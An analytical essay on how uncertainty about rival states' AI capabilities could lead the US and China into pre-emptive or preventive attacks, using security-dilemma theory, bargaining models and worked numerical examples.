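# The digital Hobbesian trap: how hidden AI capabilities could push rival states to attack first

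## The Hobbesian trap and the security dilemma

A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which each of two parties attacks, or prepares to, only because it fears that the other will. The standard example is a homeowner who comes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar left, but both may shoot because waiting could be fatal. Political scientists and economists use the same reasoning to explain some wars, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to rival states, above all the United States and China. They worry about opacity, meaning a state's inability to tell what AI capabilities a rival has or will soon have. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts warn that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff" as they race for supremacy.

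### Fear without a villain

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live with no power above them to keep order. He found three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, glory for reputation, and diffidence, which at the time meant distrust, for safety.

Hobbes's argument about diffidence starts from equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a plot or by joining with others, so strength alone protects nobody. Anyone with a good house or field must expect that others may come for it. The most reasonable protection, Hobbes thought, is "anticipation", which means overpowering other people by force or trickery before they become a danger. He believed that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, while the rest would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds". But conquerors grow stronger with each conquest,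 and a person who only defends will sooner or later face someone too strong to resist, so peaceful people attack as well. Hobbes says little about how to tell a conqueror from a peaceful neighbour, but his argument holds only if people can't do so in time. Two peaceful sides can therefore end up fighting because each thinks the other might be a conqueror.

Hobbes thought that kings lived in this condition too, like gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, and he mentioned their forts, guns and spies. Yet he did not think that this made ordinary life miserable, since the same weapons protected the work of the kings' subjects. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives a plausible reason why states escape the worst of this condition, which is that they are much harder to destroy than people. A state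 that can survive a surprise attack or a broken promise can wait to see what its rival does, while a more vulnerable state has to react to the first ambiguous sign. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how vulnerable their country was. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether it would make great powers as vulnerable as the individuals Hobbes described.

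In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described how such fear might grow. If one side sees a small chance that the other will attack, it feels a small temptation to strike first. The other side knows this, which gives it a new reason to strike. The first side can work that out too, and so on. Schelling called this compounding a "multiplier" effect and asked whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. Formal models can answer that question under stated assumptions.

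The online review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's warning that too great a capacity for surprise attack may lead the enemy to strike first, so as not to lose its weapons. It also quotes his report of a paradox from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can bring their government convincing evidence that no attack is in preparation. If Szilard was right, secrecy can endanger the side that keeps it, which is the core of the worry about hidden AI. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, Schelling treated military cooperation with a potential enemy as a way to improve one's own military position.

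The idea of the Hobbesian trap is older than the name, and some writers prefer "Schelling's dilemma". The psychologist Steven Pinker has applied the term "Hobbesian trap" to conflicts ranging from tribal feuds to the Cuban missile crisis, and the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström used it as the title of a handbook chapter in 2010. "Digital Hobbesian trap" is not an established term, and people make the argument it describes under several other names. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write of an "intense security dilemma". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* refers in its title to the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that might push the United States to race for superintelligence also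 imply that the race is extremely dangerous, partly because it could lead to war between great powers. These arguments differ, but all of them involve states that act out of fear of what a rival might be able to do with AI.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is broader than the trap. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term in 1950. He traced the dilemma to the absence of any authority above states and did not think it explained every war. The British historian Herbert Butterfield, who described much the same predicament at about the same time, traced it to human fear and sin and thought it lay behind all war. Later work mostly follows Herz, and Jervis's 1978 article gave the idea its current form.

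Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also seize German colonies and trade. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that Germany ran no comparable risk, because no naval victory could bring the British closer to Berlin. The Germans disagreed. Such a dilemma can continue for decades as an arms race without any fighting. It becomes a Hobbesian trap when striking first looks better than waiting.

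Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. He splits this into whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attacking force, and whether it is better to strike or to absorb the blow with the forces both sides already have. The first question matters most for arms races and the second in a crisis. In 1914 the continental armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an advantage the other could not make up. Nobody believed this about fighting at sea, given submarines, mines and coastal guns, so the navies prepared to defend themselves while the armies rushed to attack.

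The other variable is whether a state can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts cannot invade anybody, while weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack. Many weapons fall in between. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they also get a warning when someone starts to buy the tools of conquest. Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds:

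| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can all be fairly secure |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history belongs in the top right cell. He treated nuclear weapons as a special case. No state can stop a large nuclear attack, but if a state's weapons can survive one and it can then retaliate (a "second-strike capability"), attacking it is pointless. This has much the same effect as a strong defence.

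AI seems to belong in the top row. Rendall and colleagues point out that it could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining an adversary's cyber defences, and that, unlike planes or missiles, it "escapes easy counting". A rival may be able to estimate compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI, which is measured in chips or in operations (FLOP). But the number of chips doesn't show what abilities an AI has or what they are for. The choice of column is much more contentious. Some analysts fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons or to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could stop even AI far cleverer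 than people from neutralising a nuclear deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, also treats second-strike forces as decisive, arguing that the more confidence states have in them, the less likely they are to build AI into their forces in ways that speed up escalation. On that view AI sits in the top right cell for now, and the fear is that it will move left. The armies of 1914 were wrong about the power of the offensive, and Rendall and colleagues expect that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

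Jervis's reason for thinking that states usually get a warning also looks weaker for AI. He assumed that a state cannot disguise its purchases of offensive weapons and needs a fair amount of time to make them, which was true of battleships. If AI systems come to speed up AI research, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, a large jump in capability could happen quickly and inside buildings that look the same from outside.

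### What a state might be afraid of

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes that the other side is about to attack. It launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The motives differ, although people often use the words interchangeably. Pre-emption depends on the advantage of moving first, while prevention depends on an expected shift in power. Jervis quotes Bismarck, the German chancellor, arguing both for and against preventive war. Bismarck compared it to suicide "from fear of death", but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

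Strictly speaking, the Hobbesian trap is about pre-emption, whereas most scenarios of attack over AI are preventive. A government that sabotages a foreign data centre fears what the finished system would let its rival do, and may not expect an imminent attack. The trap can still apply to AI because the two motives can combine. If China believed that the United States might strike Chinese data centres to protect an American lead, China would have a pre-emptive reason to strike first.

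There is also a difference between doubting what a rival can do and doubting what it wants. French nuclear weapons could destroy London, and British governments do not plan for that, since they have little doubt about French intentions. Between adversaries, both doubts are usually present. Political scientists use the term private information for what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other cannot observe. Opacity about AI is private information about strength, at least where the state itself knows how good its AI is. (It may not: Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.)

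More openness could reduce that kind of doubt. It would do much less to solve a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Jervis stresses that leaders who sincerely accept the present order cannot bind their successors or even their future selves. A state could show a rival every AI model it owns and still have no convincing way to promise that it will be restrained in ten years. So someone who thinks the danger comes from hidden capabilities will expect far more from inspection than someone who thinks it comes from shifting power.

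### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard, while *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) avoids the term and uses "powerful AI" for AI that outperforms humans at most or all such tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

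These systems matter to the trap mainly because they might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Against a nuclear power, the leading state would need to escape retaliation. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast described three ways to do this: finding and destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, including those on submarines and mobile launchers; disabling the networks that carry the order to fire; or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches in reply.

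Experts and commentators disagree sharply about whether AI could do any of this. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would then gain such an advantage at more than 50%. A commenter on the essay who had looked into the question put it below 10%, arguing that almost none of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably defeat a second strike. Both figures are personal judgements, and the gap between them, at least fivefold, suggests that nobody knows. *Demonstrating Restraint* accepts that a demanding set of technical conditions would have to hold, but adds that foreign governments might be extremely worried anyway. Because governments act on what they believe, that worry may matter more to the trap than whether the conditions would hold.

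### The main positions

Rendall and colleagues hold that uncertainty about AI makes war more likely, because two states may both expect to win or may each fear that the other is about to pull ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs their argument. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* represents the sceptical view that moving first brings smaller gains than people expect, so states have little reason to attack over AI. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* favours verification that does not reveal sensitive details. Verification means checking, by agreed technical means or inspection,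 that a party keeps its promises. Others doubt that this can be done without revealing such details. They point to the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access needed to prove compliance may also reveal secrets or weaknesses, perhaps even showing an attacker where to strike. A final group looks for ways to reassure rivals without inspectors. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that a leading state build restraint into its own AI systems and institutions. Another option is confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

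## How fear alone can lead two peaceful states to attack

A small example shows how the fear that Schelling described could lead two rational states to attack each other. Each state must choose whether to hold or strike without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

| | Rival holds | Rival strikes |
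|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 10 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 6 | 3 |

Both states are peaceful in the sense that each does best when neither attacks, but each does worst if it holds back while the other attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay.

If the rival strikes with probability p, holding is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average and striking is worth 6 × (1 − p) + 3p, or 6 − 3p. Holding is better as long as p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Even a state that saw a 50% chance of attack would do better to wait, since holding would be worth 5 on average and striking 4.5.

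The situation is worse if peace is also risky. Let q be the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage after both sides hold, and suppose that living under such a rival is worth 1 instead of 10. Mutual holding is now worth 10 − 9q, and the highest p that a state can tolerate falls to (4 − 9q)/(7 − 9q). That is 51% when q is 0.1, about 30% when q is 0.3 and only 12% when q is 0.4. Once q passes 4/9 (about 44%), mutual holding is worth less than a successful surprise attack, so striking is the better choice whatever the rival does.

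Here p is the pre-emptive motive and q is the preventive motive. Hidden AI capabilities mainly affect q, because a government that does not know how advanced a rival's AI is cannot easily rule out a breakthrough.

But a high q on one side leads to a high p on the other. Suppose that state A puts q at 0.5, perhaps wrongly, while state B is not worried about A's AI. A will strike regardless. If B realises this, it expects to get 0 by holding and 3 by striking, so it strikes too, even though it had no quarrel with A and may not have had the AI that A feared.

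The result depends heavily on the value of 6 for a first strike, which assumes that a state can attack first and still do fairly well. If retaliation cut that value to 2, q would have to exceed 8/9 before attacking became the better choice against a rival that was sure to hold. This is why the survival of nuclear forces matters so much to the argument about AI.

### How small doubts spread

The example doesn't explain where p comes from. Each side's estimate depends on what the other is thinking, including what the other thinks about it. Suppose that neither government is sure what kind of leader it faces, and that both would describe the possibilities as follows (again, the figures are only illustrations):

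| Share of possible leaders | Strike if they see a risk of attack of at least | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | They strike regardless | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 45% |
| 25% | 45% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% |

Everyone knows that the risk of attack is at least 10%, because 10% of possible leaders are aggressive. That risk is enough to make another 15% of leaders attack out of fear, which raises the risk to 25%. At 25%, another 20% will attack, and so on until the risk reaches 100%. In the end, 90% of leaders attack only because they do not feel safe.

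Now suppose that the leaders in the second row would attack only if the risk reached 12%, rather than 10%. The aggressive tenth alone doesn't pose enough risk to make them attack, and nobody further down the table has a reason to attack either, so the risk stays at 10%. With the payoffs used earlier, a leader with a 12% threshold estimates q at about 0.40, and one with a 10% threshold estimates it at about 0.41. No intelligence service could measure a rival's AI prospects that finely, so it would be very hard to know in advance whether a given rivalry was stable.

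Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general version of this. In their model, two states choose whether to build new weapons. Each leader knows how much he would lose by building, in money or in other goals given up, but not how much his rival would lose. A leader who goes without the weapons while his rival builds them loses d, which is more than any leader would lose by building. A few leaders would build even if they were certain their rival would not.

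F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost is c or less. The "multiplier condition" is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost. A leader with cost c will build once he sees a risk of roughly c/d, so the condition means that there are always enough leaders with lower costs to make him build too. If it holds, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning alone), no matter how rare aggressive leaders are.

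The chain of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model needs leaders of every intermediate kind, each similar enough to the last to become afraid too. If both sides have a fairly precise idea of each other's costs, the chain has gaps and can stop. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or only want security. In Kydd's model, a small risk of meeting a greedy state gives the others no reason to arm. The trap therefore requires broad uncertainty about a rival, and a slight suspicion that a fanatic runs it is not enough.

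The spiral also requires each leader to be uncertain about the other. If everyone can see that one leader has little desire to arm, the spiral need not start, even if the other's intentions remain unknown. This offers hope to anyone trying to calm a rivalry, since making one government's intentions clear may be enough.

Talking can help too, even if each leader's message carries no penalty and binds nobody. The messages are informative because not every leader claims to be a dove. Leaders with a middling appetite for arms care most about matching the rival, and they can do better by announcing that they are hawks. Two self-declared hawks then both refrain from arming, a hawk and a dove both arm, and two doves refrain unless one of them is an aggressive leader in disguise. Once the middling leaders have identified themselves, the chain is broken and the doves can trust each other. If aggressive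 leaders are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The drawback is that aggressive leaders sometimes fool peaceful ones, as Hitler did with the naval agreement of 1935.

These results may apply only partly to AI, because Baliga and Sjöström modelled arming rather than attack. They warn that their results on talk are irrelevant to the outbreak of war if the advantage of moving first is large. Reassurance about a rival's plans would not stop a leader who would strike even a peaceful rival, like the state with q above 4/9. They also point out that talk can't fix a faulty warning system. Talk can address doubts about a rival's intentions, but much of the worry about AI concerns the rival's capabilities.

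### Thinking about what the rival is thinking

In these models, the leaders follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, studied players who follow it for only one or two steps. Their simulation involves two civilisations in space, a very different setting from the rivalry between the US and China, but it includes both fear of future weakness and doubt about motives.

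A weaker civilisation is growing and may overtake a stronger one. The stronger one can attack while it is still ahead, and an attack wipes out everything the weaker one has built. The civilisation attacked loses 1 point. A benign attacker loses 0.1 points, for moral reasons, and a selfish attacker loses none. Selfish civilisations in the stronger position always attacked, so the interesting results concern the benign ones.

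When a benign civilisation assumed its rival acted at random, it attacked more often the surer it was of losing its lead. When it treated the rival as a reasoning agent and knew the rival was benign too, it never attacked, however sure it was of losing its lead. Kuusela and Roy then had it believe there was a 50% chance that the rival was selfish. It still never attacked if it thought it would probably keep its lead, but it attacked up to about 23% of the time if it was fairly sure of falling behind.

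That 23% has an error of nearly 25 percentage points either way, so it is too imprecise to rely on. The pattern is more convincing, with attacks in all four of the settings where the stronger side was most confident of falling behind, and in none of the sixteen settings where motives were not in doubt. The civilisations that reasoned least also attacked, and deeper reasoning stopped the attacks completely when the rival's motives were clear, although the paper's title suggests that deeper reasoning strengthens the trap.

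In this simulation, the stronger side attacked when it was confident about its rival's growth but didn't know its rival's motives. This casts doubt on the idea that revealing how fast each country's AI is improving would prevent war.

Doubt about motives also led the weaker civilisation to hide its technology. It could do so for a small penalty, but almost never did when both sides knew that the other was benign. When they were unsure, it hid its technology between 30% and 50% of the time.

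The setting leaves out much that keeps real states at peace. The civilisations can't send each other messages, the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate, and no third party is watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows how much the absence of third parties can matter. If there is an even chance that some unobserved party will intervene, on either side, no argument for striking first works unless it assumes something about how that party behaves. The exception is an agent that knows every other option would destroy it. Real governments know which other governments exist, but often don't know how they would respond to an attack on a data centre.

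### Secrets and bluffs

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there ought to be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made their failure to find one the central puzzle about war, and criticised the usual accounts of the security dilemma for ignoring it. Those accounts describe how an insecure state arms and frightens its neighbour into attacking, but not why the two could not have made a deal first. Fearon also doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

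In his example, two states can divide $100 or fight over it, at a cost of $20 each. If the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy both. But only a large disagreement rules out every split. With these costs, the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 140%. The more destructive a war would be, the more overconfident the states can be and still have a split they would both accept.

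Hidden AI capabilities could produce such disagreements, since each government would know about its own unreleased systems but not its rival's. But Fearon argued that ignorance alone can't fully explain war. Both sides know that they lack information, and both would gain by sharing what they know and making a deal, so the underlying cause of war is whatever stops them from doing so.

He answers that states have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or conceal it because disclosure would make the state vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. Rivals know this, so they discount what it tells them. In July 1914, for example, Germany's foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings in advance as "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

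In Fearon's bargaining model, a state changes nothing by announcing what it would fight over if the announcement carries no risk or expense. Every state, resolute or not, would announce whatever got it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing. Talk can stop an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some leaders there mainly want to avoid a mismatch with the rival, while the states in Fearon's model are haggling for more. Talks about AI would probably involve both motives, so they should do more to reduce the fear of attack than to settle who gets to lead.

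States can make themselves more believable by sending signals that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising troops or stationing them abroad. But convincing signals often create a real risk of war. A government could prove that its AI was powerful by shutting down part of a rival's power grid, but doing so might well start a war.

Fearon's model assumes that states already have secrets. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori asked why states would create such secrets if uncertainty can lead to a costly war. In their model, states secretly choose their military strength and then bargain. If each side could predict exactly how much the other had armed, and they always reached a settlement, neither would ever use its weapons. Each could then secretly save the money and still get the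 same settlement, because its rival would assume it had armed. But if both sides did this, either could gain by secretly arming again. Perfect predictability therefore can't last, so states keep each other guessing about their strength, which creates some risk of war.

If this is right, opacity about AI is partly a choice, and a better way to measure AI would not end it unless governments wanted their rivals to see the results.

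### When both sides know everything

The political scientist Robert Powell thought his field paid too much attention to secrets. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that explanations based on missing information account poorly for long wars and give an odd reading of some historical cases. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, so a war that began because they disagreed about this should end once they have learned the answer, yet many wars last for years.

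His alternative is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has anything to hide. In another made-up example, two states will divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war now would decide how both sums are divided and cost each side $20. The declining state has a 90% chance of winning now but would have only a 10% chance next year. War now is worth $160 to the declining state, which is 90% of $200 minus the $20 cost. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most $100 this year. Next year the rising state could expect $70 from a war, so it will not leave its rival more than $30. Peace is therefore worth at most $130 to the declining state, so it attacks.

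Yet both states could do better. If the rising state gave up everything this year and $70 next year, the declining state would get $170 instead of $160, and the rising state would get $30 instead of nothing. Both can work this out, but next year the rising state would rather fight for an expected $70 than honor the deal and keep $30, and the declining state can foresee that. Inspections would not help, because no facts are hidden.

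This kind of war requires a large and fast shift in power. If the declining state's chances slipped only from 90% to 70%, peace could be worth as much as $190 to it, and the two states would easily reach a deal. In the past, countries usually overtook one another over decades, which left time for many small adjustments. Many people fear AI because they think it could compress such a shift into a year or two. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through economies and armies should worry much less about this kind of war.

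Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to states' inability to make binding promises. In his account, this inability can cause pre-emptive war as well as preventive war, because a state that would briefly gain power by striking first cannot promise to forgo that advantage. As Fearon notes, Powell also argued in 1989 that Schelling's spiral of reciprocal fear does not arise between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem shows that it can arise under their assumptions, so the disagreement is about which assumptions fit a nuclear crisis.

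Delaney applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more important. That seems right for the most extreme scenarios, where power would shift most.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't avoid the problem by reducing its own future strength. States sometimes do this by setting up demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. With AI, the rising state would have to give up some of its lead before that lead became decisive.

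### What information could and could not cure

The state that puts q at 0.3 may be averaging two possibilities that it cannot tell apart. For example, there may be even odds that the rival's AI is far from a breakthrough, with q at 0.1, or close to one, with q at 0.5. If the rival opens its laboratories and its AI turns out to be far from a breakthrough, the worried state can tolerate a 51% risk of attack instead of 30%, and both sides are safer. But if the AI turns out to be close, attacking is the worried state's better choice whatever the rival does, so it attacks when it might have held back without that information.

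Information about a rival's capabilities reduces exaggerated fears but confirms justified ones. It is therefore most useful if governments tend to overrate each other's AI, as they may well do when they have little information. A state's refusal to reveal its capabilities proves little about whether it is dangerous, because harmless states also have reasons for secrecy, including the fear of showing an attacker where they are weak.

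In principle, it is better to reduce doubt about intentions. Removing that doubt stopped the attacks by benign civilisations in Kuusela and Roy's simulation, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model it is enough for one side's preferences to be clear. This is hard in practice because governments cannot inspect motives the way they can count chips.

Developers may not know what their own next systems will be able to do, so some of the uncertainty is not private information that they could disclose. Fearon accepts that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, although he does not count this as a strictly rational explanation for war. With AI, such disagreement may be one of the more likely explanations. Two governments could read the same test results and disagree about whether a decisive advantage was two years away or twenty. Openness alone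 would not narrow that disagreement, though better science might.

The commitment problem remains even if all these doubts disappear. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes it from a pure information problem, in which states would stay at peace once they knew each other's motives and capabilities. In a commitment problem, the stronger state would still have a reason to break its word, so its incentives or options have to change. Information still matters, because a rival will want proof that the state has really given something up, but the state has to give it up first.

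## The case that hidden AI capabilities invite a first strike

The models in the last section took each state's estimate of the danger as given. Writers who think that hidden AI invites attack argue that governments would estimate the danger hastily and badly, and would fear underestimating it much more than overestimating it. Such a government could attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first.

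### Why a rival's progress is hard to judge

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold gave four reasons why the United States and China would struggle to tell how close the other was to superintelligence. He was criticising MAIM, which works only if each country notices the other's progress in time, but any state that might use force to stop a rival's AI faces the same problems.

Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold doubts that they are good guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. (In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals.) Watching hardware can also cause needless alarm. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling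 advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

Even access to the AI itself might not show what it can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, points out that recent models can use extra computing power to reason before they answer. With much more reasoning, a model can do many tasks it would otherwise fail. Its capabilities therefore depend partly on how much computing power its owner is willing to use, and the owner may not have tried using more.

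Missiles are easier to assess than AI because analysts who know their number and type can estimate what they could destroy. Rendall and colleagues warn that with AI, a state could misjudge even its own strength, because a hidden cyberattack might have compromised its systems before a confrontation.

The second problem Arnold raises is speed, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services clearly understood it. The third is that development is dispersed across at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models and several more in Europe, some with many sites, by his count. He thinks China has the easier job, because Western laboratories have lax security, while Chinese firms are closely tied to their government and harder to infiltrate. But many Chinese firms publish their models, which helps American analysts.

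Finally, spying can itself make a conflict worse. An agent who finds out how advanced a rival's AI is may also steal what is needed to catch up, and the rival can't easily tell whether the purpose was to observe or to steal. A state may also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, hoping to avoid sabotage. Arnold considers this rational, but if the other side discovered the deception, it would have good reason to distrust any later reassurance.

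### Acting on an unreliable alarm

Arnold distinguishes between two errors. A state that sees a threat that isn't there (a false positive) could start an unnecessary war, and one that misses a real threat (a false negative) could be left at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence.

An invented example shows how these two errors interact. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a rival is near a breakthrough. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the rival is near one, and in 10% of cases where it is not. In a thousand such situations, the results would be:

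| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival near a breakthrough** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Rival not near one** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. The agency is fairly good at its job, but harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that most alarms are false.

A sensible government could still attack on those odds if it considers losing the race four times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If the harm from attacking is 1 and the harm from losing is 4, the expected harm from waiting is 4 multiplied by the chance that the rival is near a breakthrough. Attacking has the lower expected harm whenever that chance is above 25%. The government would therefore attack after every alarm, even though it knows the project it hits is probably harmless.

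The figure of four could easily be too low. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that AI could speed up its own development so much that states that fell behind would find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continued. A government that believed this might rate losing ten times as bad as attacking, and so would attack at any probability above 10%. The consequences of attacking are uncertain too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a gap of several months in capabilities could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure, and notes that nobody knows where states' red lines are or how they would treat such a strike. An attacker could persuade itself that the response would be mild.

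If the government attacked only after a second, independent check also raised an alarm, the number of mistaken attacks would fall from 95 to about 10 in a thousand, and more than three quarters of its attacks would be on rivals that really were near a breakthrough. The speed of AI progress is important to Arnold's argument because a government that expects its rival to finish within days may feel unable to wait for the second check. The check would also help much less if both alarms came from the same misleading evidence, such as chip purchases.

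The example gives less support to the claim that opacity alone causes attacks. If false alarms rose from 10% to 13%, an alarm would be right less than 25% of the time, so the government would ignore it and never attack. A government with no intelligence would still put the risk at 5% and wait. At these odds, the danger comes from intelligence that is good enough to act on but wrong most of the time. Having no intelligence becomes dangerous when a breakthrough already seems likely. If the starting estimate were 30%, a government with no information would attack without an alarm, while the agency described above could reassure it by finding nothing.

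The attack also has to stop the rival's project. If it fails, the government may suffer the consequences of attacking and still lose the race. In the original example, attacking after an alarm is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 84%. That would be hard to achieve with a cyberattack, or with a strike on a project whose researchers and software could move elsewhere.

A harmless rival that knows how the agency works also has reason to be afraid, because it knows it has a 10% chance of being attacked by mistake. In the earlier example of leaders with different thresholds, a 10% risk was enough to make nearly everyone attack, although that risk came from a minority of aggressive leaders rather than from a peaceful government's mistakes. Arnold calls the result a "preemptive spiral", much like the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

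### How the case for racing becomes a case for attack

Arnold worries mostly about mistakes, but Katzke and Futerman argue that war could start even if both sides understood the situation perfectly. They address people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, such as the congressional advisory commission that recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project.

The case for racing rests on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence and to increase military power very rapidly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene early. The second belief is that states understand this advantage and put their own survival first. There would be no race with China if it didn't understand the advantage.

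But if both beliefs are true, China and Russia have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. Some Americans have given them more reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival might decide to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the United States would limit its response, rather than start an all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing. Katzke and Futerman think these milder options could make an attack more likely.

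Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment, not a prediction, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. The scenario shows why a nuclear power might want to act years before its deterrent had failed.

Katzke and Futerman describe three ways in which a country might race without a serious risk of war, and find problems with all of them:

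- Its rivals might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then it has no reason to race.
- It might hide its progress, but they think that rivals would notice the data centres, energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might think that they could win, and so prefer racing to war. That requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

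Better security doesn't solve the problem either. Without it, rivals can steal the research and erase the lead, but if they can't steal it, they may decide that force is the only way to stop the project.

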